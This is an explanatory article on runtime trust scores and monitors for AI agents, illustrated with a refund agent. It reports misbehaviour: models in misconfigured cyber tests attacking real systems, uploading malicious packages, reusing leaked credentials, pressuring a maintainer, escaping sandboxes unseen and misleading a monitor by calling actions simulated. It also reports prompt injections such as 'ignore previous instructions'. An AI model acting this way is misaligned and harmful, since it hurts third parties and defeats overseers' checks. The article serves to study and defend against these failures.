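# Runtime trust scores for AI agents, and why they are hard to compare across deployments

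## What a runtime trust score measures

A runtime trust score is a number, or a graded verdict such as "allow" or "block", that software produces while an AI agent is working. It estimates how far someone should rely on the agent or on its next action. Companies now let agents issue refunds, change code and send messages, and they can use a score to decide whether an action goes ahead at once, waits for a person or is blocked. Researchers and standards writers have proposed many such scores, most since 2025. They define "trust" differently and score different things, such as a language model, a product, one company's installation of that product or a single payment.

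### A refund agent at work

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* defines an agent as a system that independently accomplishes tasks on a user's behalf. A simple chatbot does not qualify, because its language model does not control a sequence of steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as working in a loop, in which the language model plans a step, the software around the model (the harness) carries it out through a tool, and the result goes back to the model, which plans again. A tool is any function the agent can call, from a database query to a bank transfer.

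Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that a $240 coffee grinder arrived broken and asks for the money back. The agent looks up the order, reads the refund policy and compares the customer's photograph with the product. It is about to call the payment tool to send $240 to a bank account that the customer has just supplied. OpenAI also uses a refund agent as an example, in which an attacker sends a message telling the system to ignore its instructions and send $1,000 to the attacker's account.

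A deployment consists of the shop's agent and its model version, tools, permissions, tasks, users and monitoring. A second shop that buys the same product but gives it a higher refund limit has a different deployment. Runtime is the period when the agent is working, as opposed to testing before release or review afterwards. The most important part of runtime is the interval between proposing a payment and making it. In July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore built a framework around that interval, called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime. It covers what an agent has authority to do, how a financial firm assesses proposed actions before they execute, and what records the firm keeps. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) cautions that the framework is a proposal, not regulatory guidance.

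Several facts about the pending refund could serve as evidence: the bank account is new, the photograph matches the product, and customers or banks disputed three of the agent's last hundred refunds. Each is a trust signal, a single observation that bears on how far to rely on the agent or the action. A rule combines the signals into a trust score. The rule may be a weighted sum, or it may include gates, which are conditions that must hold regardless of the other signals. The issuer is the party that computes the score and vouches for it. The relying party is whoever acts on the score, in this case the shop or perhaps the payment company.

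*AgentTrust* (2026), a May 2026 paper on intercepting tool calls, writes the arrangement down as a function. An evaluator takes the prior history *h* and a candidate action *a*, and returns four things:

(*h*, *a*) → (*v*, *r*, *c*, *e*)

The verdict *v* is allow, warn, block or review. The risk *r* is one of five levels from none to critical, the confidence *c* is between 0 and 1, and *e* is a human-readable explanation. The action may run if the verdict is "allow" or "warn", while "review" sends it to a person or a second policy. The action is a record with seven fields: its type, the tool, a description, the parameters, the raw command or query, an optional session identifier and the time. No field is dedicated to the identity of the agent or the person it acts for, so the evaluator can use this information only if it appears in the history or another field. In the grinder case, the new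 bank account would be in the parameters, but the evaluator could consider the three disputed refunds only if somebody had put them in the history.

### Five meanings of trust

Trustworthiness is how the agent would actually behave on the requests this shop receives, meaning which honest and fraudulent claims it would pay. Trust is somebody's belief about that behaviour. Reid and colleagues define trust as a stance that one actor takes towards another, and trustworthiness as the property that warrants it. Nobody can observe the property directly. Raza, Sapkota and colleagues (2025) also point out in *TRiSM for Agentic AI* that a language model's output varies from run to run, which makes consistent behaviour hard to establish. The agent might refund a broken grinder in one run and refuse the same claim in the next.

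Trust depends on who is trusting and on the task. In *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, Hu and Rong (2025) compare protocols that agents use to deal with one another, and note that one party may trust another for one task but not for a different one. For example, the payment company may trust the refund agent to send $20 but not $2,000, while the shop trusts it to send either amount.

Reputation is the shared record of what an agent has done, as others report it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper from February 2026 on how people and agents should hand tasks to agents, distinguishes reputation from trust. It defines reputation as the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability. Trust is private and depends on context. It is the belief that the delegator, who hands over the task, forms about whether the agent can do it within the stated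 constraints and as intended. An agent with a high reputation can still fall short of what a delegator requires for a particular high-stakes task. The paper uses "trust" for both the belief and the threshold the agent has to meet, but the two are better kept apart. Two payment companies could read the same record of a refund agent, form the same belief about it, and still set different thresholds because one of them loses more when a refund goes wrong.

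Tomašev and colleagues also describe how an agent can build up its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks, so that its record misleads even though every entry is true. For example, ten thousand undisputed refunds of under $20 are good evidence of how an agent will handle another small refund, but weak evidence of how it will handle one for $2,000.

Identity concerns who the agent is and who is responsible for it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the purpose of traceable identity as establishing which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation. Authority is what the agent may currently do without further approval. The shop might let its agent pay up to $100 alone and require a clerk's approval for anything more. The agent would then need approval for the $240 refund, however well it had behaved.

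An agent can have a verified identity and a bad record. For example, anyone might be able to check cryptographically that a payment request comes from a shop's registered agent, even though banks have reported the same agent for paying one fraudulent claim in ten. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), a proposed standard for listing agents on the Ethereum blockchain, allows for this by keeping identity, reputation and validation in three separate registries. According to CryptoSlate, a trade publication, registration under the standard proves that a description belongs to a given agent's entry, but not that the service behind the entry is safe or honest.

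In the reverse case, an agent has settled five thousand claims on a marketplace without a dispute, but nobody has verified its operator. That record is useful only if the same agent earned all of it, so, as Reid and colleagues note, a reputation system needs persistent identity to function. Persistence is a weaker requirement than verification, because an agent can build a record under a stable pseudonym. However, a customer cheated by a pseudonymous agent may have nobody to sue.

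An agent can also be reliable and have no permission to act. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft on how banks should document their agents, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) imagine a bank agent that handles payments that fail to reconcile. The vendor's tests show that the underlying agent reconciles accounts reliably, but the bank prohibits it from moving funds, and the control software blocks and logs any attempt. A better score would not unblock the transfer unless the bank also had a rule tying permission to the score. Hu and Rong call technical limits on an agent a substitute for trust rather than a measure of it. A shop that only lets its agent draft refunds for a clerk to send has less need to know how trustworthy the agent is.

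Proposals differ on whether to separate an agent's identity from its behaviour. *AI Identity* (2026) proposes to treat identity as a matter of degree. Observers would compare what an agent declares about itself with what it does, and keep updating their confidence that the two match. This would catch an agent with valid credentials that has started to do something else, which a one-off credential check would miss. However, a low score could come from either an impostor or a careless agent, and a shop would respond to those very differently. Hood (2026), in *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification*, a draft for a proposed agent protocol, separates the two. Its trust tier reflects how the agent's identity was established, while a separate trust score, which accompanies the identity, rates the agent's behaviour at runtime.

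### What the number is about

Suppose the clerk's screen shows 0.9 beside the pending refund. The figure could describe any of four objects.

| Object | What the 0.9 would describe | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model inside the agent, whoever uses it | The tools, instructions and permissions around the model |
| Agent | The refund product, across all the shops that run it | This shop's limits, customers and monitoring |
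| Deployment | The agent as this shop has set it up | The particular request now waiting |
| Action | This payment of $240 to this account | The agent's next payment |

A clerk who confuses one row with another can make an expensive mistake. The model may be excellent, but the shop may have mistakenly given the agent a payment credential with no spending limit.

Hsu and colleagues argue that the unit of assessment should be the deployment, because operational risk arises there and an institution can act on it there. Their description of a deployment must include at least the model and its version, the harness and its policy settings, the catalogue of tools, the credentials and roles, the operating environment, the accountable owner, and the time when all this was in force. If several agents work together, it must also include who may delegate what to whom. They give the example of a product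 that runs in one setting as a sealed test with read-only access, and in another with credentials for live systems. A score for the product would be the same in both settings, even though it could do more damage in the second. Their Agent Reliability Profile is a documented claim about one deployment, with its evidence and period of validity, and they state that it is not a single number.

Other designs evaluate individual actions. A separate paper, *AgentTrust* (June 2026), presents a "self-improving trust layer" and argues that once agents can use command lines and cloud accounts, trust should be assessed for each action rather than for the agent as a whole, since one tool call can delete a file system or leak a secret. *Real-Time Trust Verification for Safe Agentic Actions using TrustBench* (2026) describes a system that also evaluates each proposed action. It returns a flag (block, warn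 or proceed) and a separate score for each aspect of trust, and it names specific violations, such as a citation to a source that does not exist.

The refund agent shows why each action needs its own score. After a month with a spotless record, the agent may read a customer's message that contains hidden instructions and send its next payment to a thief. A deployment score of 0.9 and an action score of 0.2 would then both be correct. Hu and Rong make the general point that someone can manipulate a well-regarded agent at runtime into acting against its record. But scores for single actions can miss patterns. Thirty refunds of $49 to the same bank account may each look ordinary, and an evaluator that sees one payment at a time would pass them all. The May *AgentTrust* function takes the history as an input alongside the action, which makes it possible to notice the pattern.

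### Benchmarks, guardrails and surveys

Before the shop bought its agent, the vendor probably showed it a benchmark result, a score on a fixed set of test tasks. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) observe in *Machine Psychometrics* that such a result indicates how a system performs under specified conditions, but does not by itself show how it behaves under ambiguity, social pressure or prolonged interaction. A test set of straightforward refund claims would reveal little about how the agent would handle a customer who argues for twenty messages and grows angrier with each. The result also stays the same if the agent later starts paying the wrong people. Hsu and colleagues accept that benchmark evidence can reduce what a deployment must still demonstrate, but not that it can replace evidence about the deployment itself.

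Detailed scores of an agent's real work can come too late to count as runtime scores. *AgentAudit* (2026) describes a system that records everything an agent does during a task and evaluates the record only after the task ends. Each of its modules gives a score and a separate confidence in that score, both from 0 to 100. A score of 20 with a confidence of 95 means the evaluator is confident that the agent performed poorly. By the time these scores arrive, the shop has already refunded the $240, though it could use the result when scoring the next refund.

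OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* describes a guardrail as an automatic check that returns true or false and halts the run if the result is true. In the refund example in OpenAI's practical guide, several checks on the incoming message produce one flag, "is_safe", and only a safe message leads to the refund function. Such a flag does not show whether a refund passed barely or easily. The developer can also mark a tool as needing approval, in which case the run pauses until a person or a policy decides. The practical guide recommends rating each tool as low, medium or high risk, based on factors such as reversibility and financial impact. The developer assigns this rating in advance, so it is the same for a $5 refund and a $5,000 one.

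There is no sharp line between a guardrail and a score, because someone eventually has to turn any graded score into a decision. The May *AgentTrust* paper, for example, reduces its four verdicts to a yes or no on whether the action may run. With grades, the people who set the limits can also see how close a refund came to being refused, and can move the threshold without rebuilding the check.

Surveys of trust, by contrast, measure what users believe about an agent. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) includes a simulated survey, in which a language model receives a persona, a scenario and the log of an interaction so far, and estimates how much a user would trust the agent. The model rates five constructs, including understandability, perceived technical competence and reliability. Its instructions forbid inferring that an action succeeded merely because the agent claims it did, but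 the result is still an estimate of a user's belief. That estimate is useful to developers because people who distrust a sound agent will not use it. However, a refund agent that explains every step politely and clearly could score very well even if it sent the money to the wrong account.

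## The case for measuring trust while the agent is working

The argument for runtime trust scores has four premises:

1. Agents take actions that are costly or impossible to undo.
2. They act too fast and too often for people to review each action.
3. Tests before release do not settle how an agent will behave in a given deployment.
4. Software can compute a measure of trust in time, and the measure is informative enough to improve decisions.

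If all four premises hold, whoever runs an agent should compute such a score and use it to decide which actions go ahead. The first three premises establish a need, and the fourth is that a score can meet it. The conclusion also depends on an unlisted assumption that nothing simpler, such as a lower spending limit, would work as well.

### Actions that are hard to undo

The first premise is true of only some actions. When the refund agent looks up an order or drafts a reply, the shop can easily repeat or discard the step. But if a thief receives the $240 payment for the grinder and withdraws it, the shop will probably never get the money back. A Google paper on agent security, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, lists deleting large amounts of data, authorising significant payments and changing security settings as critical or irreversible actions. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues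 (2026) write in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* that errors can also accumulate as an agent repeats its loop. For example, an agent that misreads the refund policy in the morning may keep misapplying it all day.

How much a company can undo also depends on how soon somebody notices. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour. By then 15 systems had installed it, and the model had used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database, which removing the package did not undo.

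### More actions than people can review

*Beyond Zero* (2026), a Google paper on company security, argues that older access controls assumed that users were human and acted at human speed, and that neither assumption is now sufficient. Some arithmetic shows the size of the problem. Suppose a large retailer's agent takes 50,000 actions a day and a clerk needs one minute to review each:

50,000 × 1 minute = 50,000 minutes ≈ 833 hours

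That would occupy 104 clerks on eight-hour shifts. Now suppose that a score ranks the actions, the retailer sends only the lowest-scored 1% to people, and 10 of the day's actions are harmful. If 6 of those 10 are in the lowest-scored 1%, the options look like this:

| What people review | Hours a day | Harmful actions they see, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | 833 | 10 |
| A random 1% | 8.3 | 0.1 on average |
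| The lowest-scored 1% | 8.3 | 6 |

In the same working day, a clerk who uses the score finds sixty times as many harmful actions as random checks would. However, the clerk never sees four of the harmful actions and has to pick out the other six from among 494 harmless ones. The calculation also assumes that a minute is enough to recognise each harmful action.

The volumes can be far larger. When Anthropic searched its own records for similar incidents, it scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, and the first automated pass flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%. One full-time reviewer spending a minute on each would need more than 70 years to read them. Anthropic used Claude for the second pass. No agent was waiting for a decision, because the search took place after the fact, but it shows that even a flagged 2% can be far too much for people to review.

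Agents' output is also growing quickly. Inc. Russia reports on a letter that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, sent to the prime minister in November 2026. According to the letter, the average OpenAI researcher directs nearly six eight-hour days' worth of agent work each day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. Many of the letter's statistics are the developers' own estimates. If agents write more code than people can check, companies will have to hand the checking to other AI systems.

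None of this applies to a small shop with 60 refunds a day, where a clerk can review every one in an hour. Even at the large retailer, the review workload depends on how many actions could do serious damage. If 49,000 of the 50,000 are lookups and drafts, reviewing the remaining 1,000 takes about 17 hours, which two clerks could cover with a little overtime.

### What tests before release leave open

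Anthropic's assessment covers four incidents, all in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. Each test was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model must break into a fictional network and retrieve secret data. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, so models that had been told they were in a simulation could reach real systems.

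Besides the PyPI case, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company whose name was similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into an outsider's system and stopped once it realised the system was real. An early version of Opus 4.6 attacked third parties after it tried to abandon its task and failed.

Anthropic had found no warning of misbehaviour this severe in its audits before release. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope. This is good evidence for the third premise, because the harm depended on a combination of settings that nobody had tested. A shop can create an untested combination just as easily, for example by giving its refund agent a new payment credential.

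The models' belief in what they had been told does not seem to fully explain their behaviour. Anthropic tested this explanation for Mythos 5 by rerunning it from points in the record with edited evidence. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A separate incident at AISI in July 2026 supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then rebuilt the test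 in simulation. The model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

These cases are poor evidence of how often an ordinary agent will misbehave. The testers had told the models to attack something and had switched off the usual safeguards, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in normal use. Anthropic's first search, in July, found only three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. But failures this rare are hard to catch in testing. If all runs were alike, a test of 1,000 runs would have only about a 2% chance of finding one.

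Another difficulty is that models increasingly suspect they are being tested. AISI published findings on this in December 2026. In one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of episodes, according to a report on the findings by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A model can consider this without acting on it, but the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that in 43% of Anthropic's own audit transcripts for this model, a judge linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Cheema criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour.

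Tests can understate as well as overstate how well an agent behaves in real use. Researchers at OpenAI tested whether six models respect warnings when working as coding agents, and compared the results with approximately matched cases from real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, against 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. What they thought the test was for seems to have mattered most. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they guessed its purpose correctly, but in only 22.8% where they thought it tested resistance to malicious instructions.

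OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better results on this test still tended to do better in real use. A shop could therefore reasonably use such a test to choose between two agents, but not to predict how many of its 50,000 daily actions will go wrong. The third premise depends only on the test's inability to make that prediction.

The premise also applies to the scores. Developers usually validate a score on test cases too, so a score that identifies 6 of 10 harmful actions in the laboratory may identify 3 or 8 of 10 in deployment.

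### Whether a score can be quick and informative enough

TrustBench and AgentTrust evaluate an action before it runs, so their speed is mostly an engineering matter. Speed is harder to achieve for measures that look for changes in behaviour over time. Shukla (2025), in *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems*, proposes an algorithm that compares each of about fifteen metrics with its own recent average and combines them into five scores. It raises an alarm when one score, or the combination of all five, is unusual compared with the agent's history. In ten simulated runs, the algorithm took an average of 5.6 seconds to detect "goal drift" (agents departing from their specification), compared with 12.3 seconds for fixed thresholds. False alarms fell from 4.5% to 0.9%, and the monitoring added less than 3% to the computing work.

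The large retailer's 50,000 actions a day average one every 1.7 seconds, so about three actions would finish before the alarm. If the false-alarm rates carried over to single actions, a 0.9% rate would mean 450 false alarms and 7.5 hours of review a day. Shukla also reports that catching 95% of anomalies raises the false-alarm rate to 7.5%, which would mean 3,750 false alarms and more than 62 hours of review a day. The drift was artificial, so real drift could be harder to spot.

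Being informative is a separate requirement, since a score is only useful if it changes what somebody does. Let *p* be the probability that an action is harmful, *L* the loss if it goes ahead, and *c* the cost of a review that would stop it. Review is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > *c*

If a minute of the clerk's time costs $0.50, a $240 refund is worth reviewing when *p* is above about 0.2%, and a $20 refund when *p* is above 2.5%. A score that separates 1% risks from 5% risks doesn't help with the $240 refunds, because the clerk should review both, but it does help with the $20 refunds, where only the 5% risks are worth reviewing. Whether a score is informative enough therefore depends partly on the deployment.

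Anthropic's tests of its own monitors are the best evidence here because they use records of real harm. One of these monitors, the classifier behind "auto mode" in Anthropic's programming product Claude Code, checks proposed actions before they run. In three of the incidents, it would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and 7% of the research model's. These are shares of all actions, so they don't measure what fraction of the harmful ones it would have stopped. Anthropic suggests that the 7% figure is low because the attack looked like a normal exercise, which the classifier's instructions said not to block. In a limited number of reruns, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack after a block, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action by another route and was blocked again.

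A second monitor, which reads records afterwards, did much worse on the most serious case, flagging only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. This was because the model's written reasoning repeatedly described everything as simulated, and the monitor treated that as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Monitors should still take reasoning into account. In the research model's case, the monitor would probably have found nothing if the model had not written down the harm it noticed. When AISI tested a monitor that sees only actions, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts to leave the weakest simulated sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models, 凤凰网 reports. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of episodes in which the model refused to try, and the monitor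 caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these results, that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

The fourth premise is therefore the weakest. Some monitors would have stopped some serious harm, but their success varied greatly between incidents. A retailer that replaces its agent's model may also find last year's score less informative.

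### Narrow permissions instead of a score

Perhaps the retailer could get the same protection by restricting what its agent can do. *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, 2026) makes this case using a refund agent as its example. An attacker with a $149 order tells the agent to ignore its instructions, refund $10,000 and print secret settings from the computer it runs on. Saboo and Dong assume that such a message may fool the model, so they put the protection outside it. The agent has to sign every database change cryptographically, any code it writes runs in a sandbox with no network access, and a gateway applies fixed rules to messages and payments.

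The gateway's rules suggest that hard limits work better than trying to recognise an attack. One rule looks for suspicious phrases, including "ignore previous instructions". The attacker wrote "ignore all previous instructions", so the rule as printed would let the message through. A second rule, which doesn't use a score, blocks any refund command that does not contain the figure 149.00, so it would stop the $10,000 payment however persuasive the message was.

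The incidents also support this objection. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. AISI now says that such environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. OpenAI's security guidance for companies requires permission controls to stay effective when an agent is mistaken or misaligned.

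But a limit only works on harm that somebody can describe in advance. The demonstration's $149 rule would also allow a $149 refund to a thief who never returned the item. OpenAI describes an agent that disabled security alerts because it thought a user's request not to send Slack messages covered them. A stricter permission would have prevented this, but only if somebody had foreseen the problem. Limits can also fail, as happened with the open internet connection, and a second layer of defence is useful when they do.

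Google's proposal combines fixed permissions with risk-based decisions about each action, according to InfoQ's *Beyond Zero* (2026), a news article on the paper. That division seems right. If the retailer knows that no refund should exceed the price of the order, it should enforce that as a fixed limit, because even a very good score would sometimes let an excessive refund through. It can then use the score to assess the refunds that the rules allow, some of which are fraudulent.

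### Slower agents and weaker checks

The retailer could also slow the agent down by requiring human confirmation, which Google Cloud recommends for critical and irreversible actions. If only 200 of the 50,000 daily actions are refunds above $100, a clerk can review all of them in three hours and twenty minutes. The clerk would then see every harmful refund above $100, rather than the 6 in 10 that the score would flag.

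This works until there are more critical actions than the clerks have time to confirm. One clerk can confirm 480 actions in an eight-hour day. With 5,000 large refunds a day, the retailer would need more than ten clerks, or honest customers would have to wait. A delay without a review needs no clerk, but it helps only if new information arrives in the meantime, such as a bank reporting that the account is stolen. For many businesses, slowing down is probably the better first step, and they can add a score when the queue becomes too long.

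The last worry is that a weak score could leave the retailer worse off than no score. Suppose that clerks used to check all large refunds and caught 8 of the 10 harmful actions each day. The retailer then buys a score, sends only the lowest-scored 1% to a single clerk, and catches 6. The number of harmful actions missed each day has doubled from two to four, while the review bill has fallen and the dashboard looks reassuring. Anthropic's misled monitor showed a related problem in software rather than people, when a confident statement that nothing was at stake was enough to stop most of the scrutiny.

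Regular checks on a random sample of the actions that scored well would need a large sample to catch the harmful ones. If four in 49,500 were harmful, a clerk who checked 50 a day would find one about every 248 days. The retailer would probably learn of its score's failures much sooner from customers and banks disputing payments, but it would never learn of the ones that nobody disputes.

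## The signals a score is built from

How much harm a score catches depends first on its signals. There are six main kinds, and the refund for the broken grinder could involve all of them.

| Signal | In the grinder case | When it is available | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based check | The refund does not exceed the order price | Within milliseconds | Anyone who can edit the rules or the order record |
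| Judging model's verdict | A second model finds the claim plausible | Within a second or a few | Anyone whose text the judge reads |
| Stated confidence | The agent gives a 90% chance that the refund is correct | With the action | The agent, or whoever configures it |
| Behaviour history | Customers or banks disputed three of the last hundred refunds | After many earlier tasks | Whoever keeps the log |
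| Ratings by others | A payment company rates the agent four out of five | Often days or weeks after a task | The raters, or one person posing as many |
| Running software | The model and code match the approved version | Within seconds | Whoever controls the computer, unless its hardware signs the evidence |

Sarkar (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Autonomy in Regulated Agentic AI*, sorts signals by what makes them trustworthy. A program can verify some without a model, for example by checking whether a regulation the agent cites exists. Others depend on a label attached to the task, such as "this should go to a specialist". The rest are scores from a judging model, and they inherit its biases. Sarkar keeps the three categories apart because they fail in different ways, and the system's log records which category triggered each intervention.

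Software can check that the grinder cost $240, but judging whether such a claim should go to a fraud specialist requires labels from people who know about fraud. Sarkar's labels came from templates, not experts. A signal's category can change with how it is measured. Sarkar tests whether an answer is grounded in its source by counting the words they share. If a language model did the same test, the result would be a judge's opinion. An agent's stated confidence doesn't fit any category until somebody compares it with labelled outcomes.

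### Rule-based checks

The system in the May 2026 *AgentTrust* paper relies mainly on rules. It is aimed at agents that run commands on computers, and it checks each command before it runs:

1. It rewrites the command to undo nine kinds of disguise, without executing anything.
2. It searches every version of the command for 42 patterns that suggest risk.
3. It applies 170 rules, each with its own verdict and risk level, and keeps the most severe result.
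4. Unless the verdict is "allow", it looks for a safer command to suggest.
5. It compares the session so far with seven known attack sequences, and raises the risk level if one matches.
6. If the operator has switched on a judging model, it asks for a second opinion on unclear cases and keeps the more severe answer.

If a component crashes or the judge is unreachable, the verdict is "review", with a confidence of 0.3. But if no rule or pattern matches, the default verdict is "allow". The rules cover actions such as deleting files, exposing passwords and changing cloud permissions. A refund to a thief through an ordinary payment tool would probably match none of them, so the shop would have to write its own rules or change the default to "review".

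The confidence value is 0.60 if nothing matched, 0.80 if either a pattern or a rule matched, 0.95 if both did, and 0.97 if the session fits an attack sequence. Every clean approval therefore gets 0.60, which does not mean that the action has a 60% chance of being safe.

The paper compares the rules with simpler and slower methods on 300 scenarios:

| Method | Correct verdicts | Harmless actions flagged | Dangerous actions let through | Median time |
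|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 simple patterns | 49.3% | 0.0% | 88.4% | 0.05 ms |
| AgentTrust's rules | 95.0% | 2.3% | 5.4% | 1.72 ms |
| DeepSeek-V3 as the only judge | 82.3% | 7.5% | 2.3% | 1,345 ms |
| Rules, then DeepSeek-V3 on whatever they did not block | 88.0% | 9.0% | 0.8% | 1,461 ms |

The author wrote and labelled these scenarios while developing the system, so the 95.0% probably overstates its accuracy. The rules also got 95.4% right in the same comparison on 630 scenarios written later (a separate run gives 96.7%), but by then the author had added rules for cases the system had missed. Without the step that undoes disguises, the share of dangerous actions let through on this second set rose from 6.4% to 15.7%.

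More than half of the 630 scenarios are attacks, whereas a retailer's agent mostly takes harmless actions. The retailer described earlier has an agent that takes 50,000 actions a day, so a 2.3% false-alarm rate would mean about 1,150 false alarms a day.

An agent can also satisfy a rule without meeting its purpose. Sarkar's system blocks any answer that cites no regulation. On 12 tasks with a very simple agent, the system's fixed rules cut unsafe actions from four to one. In two later trials with a language model, the rules were never triggered. The model cited something every time it answered, and it rarely reached an answer in cases it should have passed to a person.

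### Verdicts of a judging model

A judging model can assess things that no rule anticipates, such as whether a customer's story is plausible. Adding one to AgentTrust's rules cut the share of dangerous actions let through from 5.4% to 0.8%, but nearly quadrupled false alarms. The model, DeepSeek-V3, tended to flag routine but unusual commands because it had no information about the project's policies.

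Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a judge in everyday use. Fixed rules first let through low-risk actions such as reading files, and the judge assesses the rest. It first answers only yes or no, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. It reasons through the case and decides again only if the first check flags the action.

On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, the extra reasoning cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But it also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate with the extra reasoning could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

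In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A refund judge could make the same mistake if a manager wrote "sort this customer out" and the agent treated that as approval to pay.

Anthropic's judge reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. This makes it harder for the agent, or for hostile text on a web page, to persuade the judge to approve an action. The earlier monitor accepted Mythos 5's repeated statements that everything was simulated, which is a good argument for this design. But the design also prevents the judge from telling whether the agent found a bank account number in the shop's records or made it up.

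Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the judge with human reviewers. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw an approval request for a clearly dangerous command while working on coding tasks. The testers refused 13.6% of these requests, while the judge blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a clerk who handles the shop's money. Still, their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, and a clerk's attention could fade similarly.

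Willison remains unconvinced by AI-based protection against hostile instructions because it is non-deterministic, so the same action might pass today and fail tomorrow. Willison trusts fixed limits on files and network connections much more, which fits the earlier argument for applying hard limits first and scoring only the actions they allow.

### The agent's stated confidence

Asking an agent how confident it is is easy, but the answers are often far too high. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 difficult programming tasks to agents built on three models, then had a second agent built on the same model estimate the chance that each solution was correct. The average estimate was 73% for GPT-5.2 Codex, 77% for Gemini 3 Pro and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5, while the shares of solutions that were correct were 35%, 22% and 27%, respectively.

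*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) finds the same pattern for GPT-5.1 on all five of its benchmarks. It also finds that asking for more elaborate estimates of uncertainty slightly reduced average task success, from 28.6% with the simplest method to 27.0% with the most elaborate.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) evaluates 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and distinguishes calibration from discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it states 80% confidence, and it discriminates well if it states higher confidence when it succeeds than when it fails. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on simulated customer service tasks, including refunds, but not on general research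 tasks.

Calibration is the easier of the two to repair afterwards. scikit-learn's *Probability calibration*, a guide to a widely used machine-learning library, explains how to check it: group the predictions, then compare the average prediction in each group with how often the event happened. Isotonic regression turns that comparison into a correction. It fits the observed rates as closely as possible, under the condition that a higher stated confidence never maps to a lower corrected one. Suppose the shop has checked 1,000 old refunds:

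| Stated confidence | Refunds | Correct | Observed rate | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 80 | 40% | 40% |
| 70% | 200 | 110 | 55% | 50% |
| 80% | 200 | 90 | 45% | 50% |
| 90% | 200 | 120 | 60% | 60% |
| 100% | 200 | 150 | 75% | 75% |

The observed rate drops between the 70% and 80% groups, which breaks the condition, so the method merges them. Together they have 200 correct out of 400, which gives 50% for both. When the agent says it is 90% sure about the grinder, the shop now reads this as 60%. The scikit-learn documentation advises against using the method with far fewer than 1,000 examples because it tends to fit noise in the data.

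The correction never reverses the order of two refunds, so it can't repair poor discrimination. Gemini's estimates in the programming study were nearly all close to 100%, whatever the outcome. Isotonic regression would turn them into something like 22% for every task, which is right on average but useless for choosing which tasks to check. The usual measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Kaddour and colleagues report values from 0.51 to 0.58 for estimates made after the work was done.

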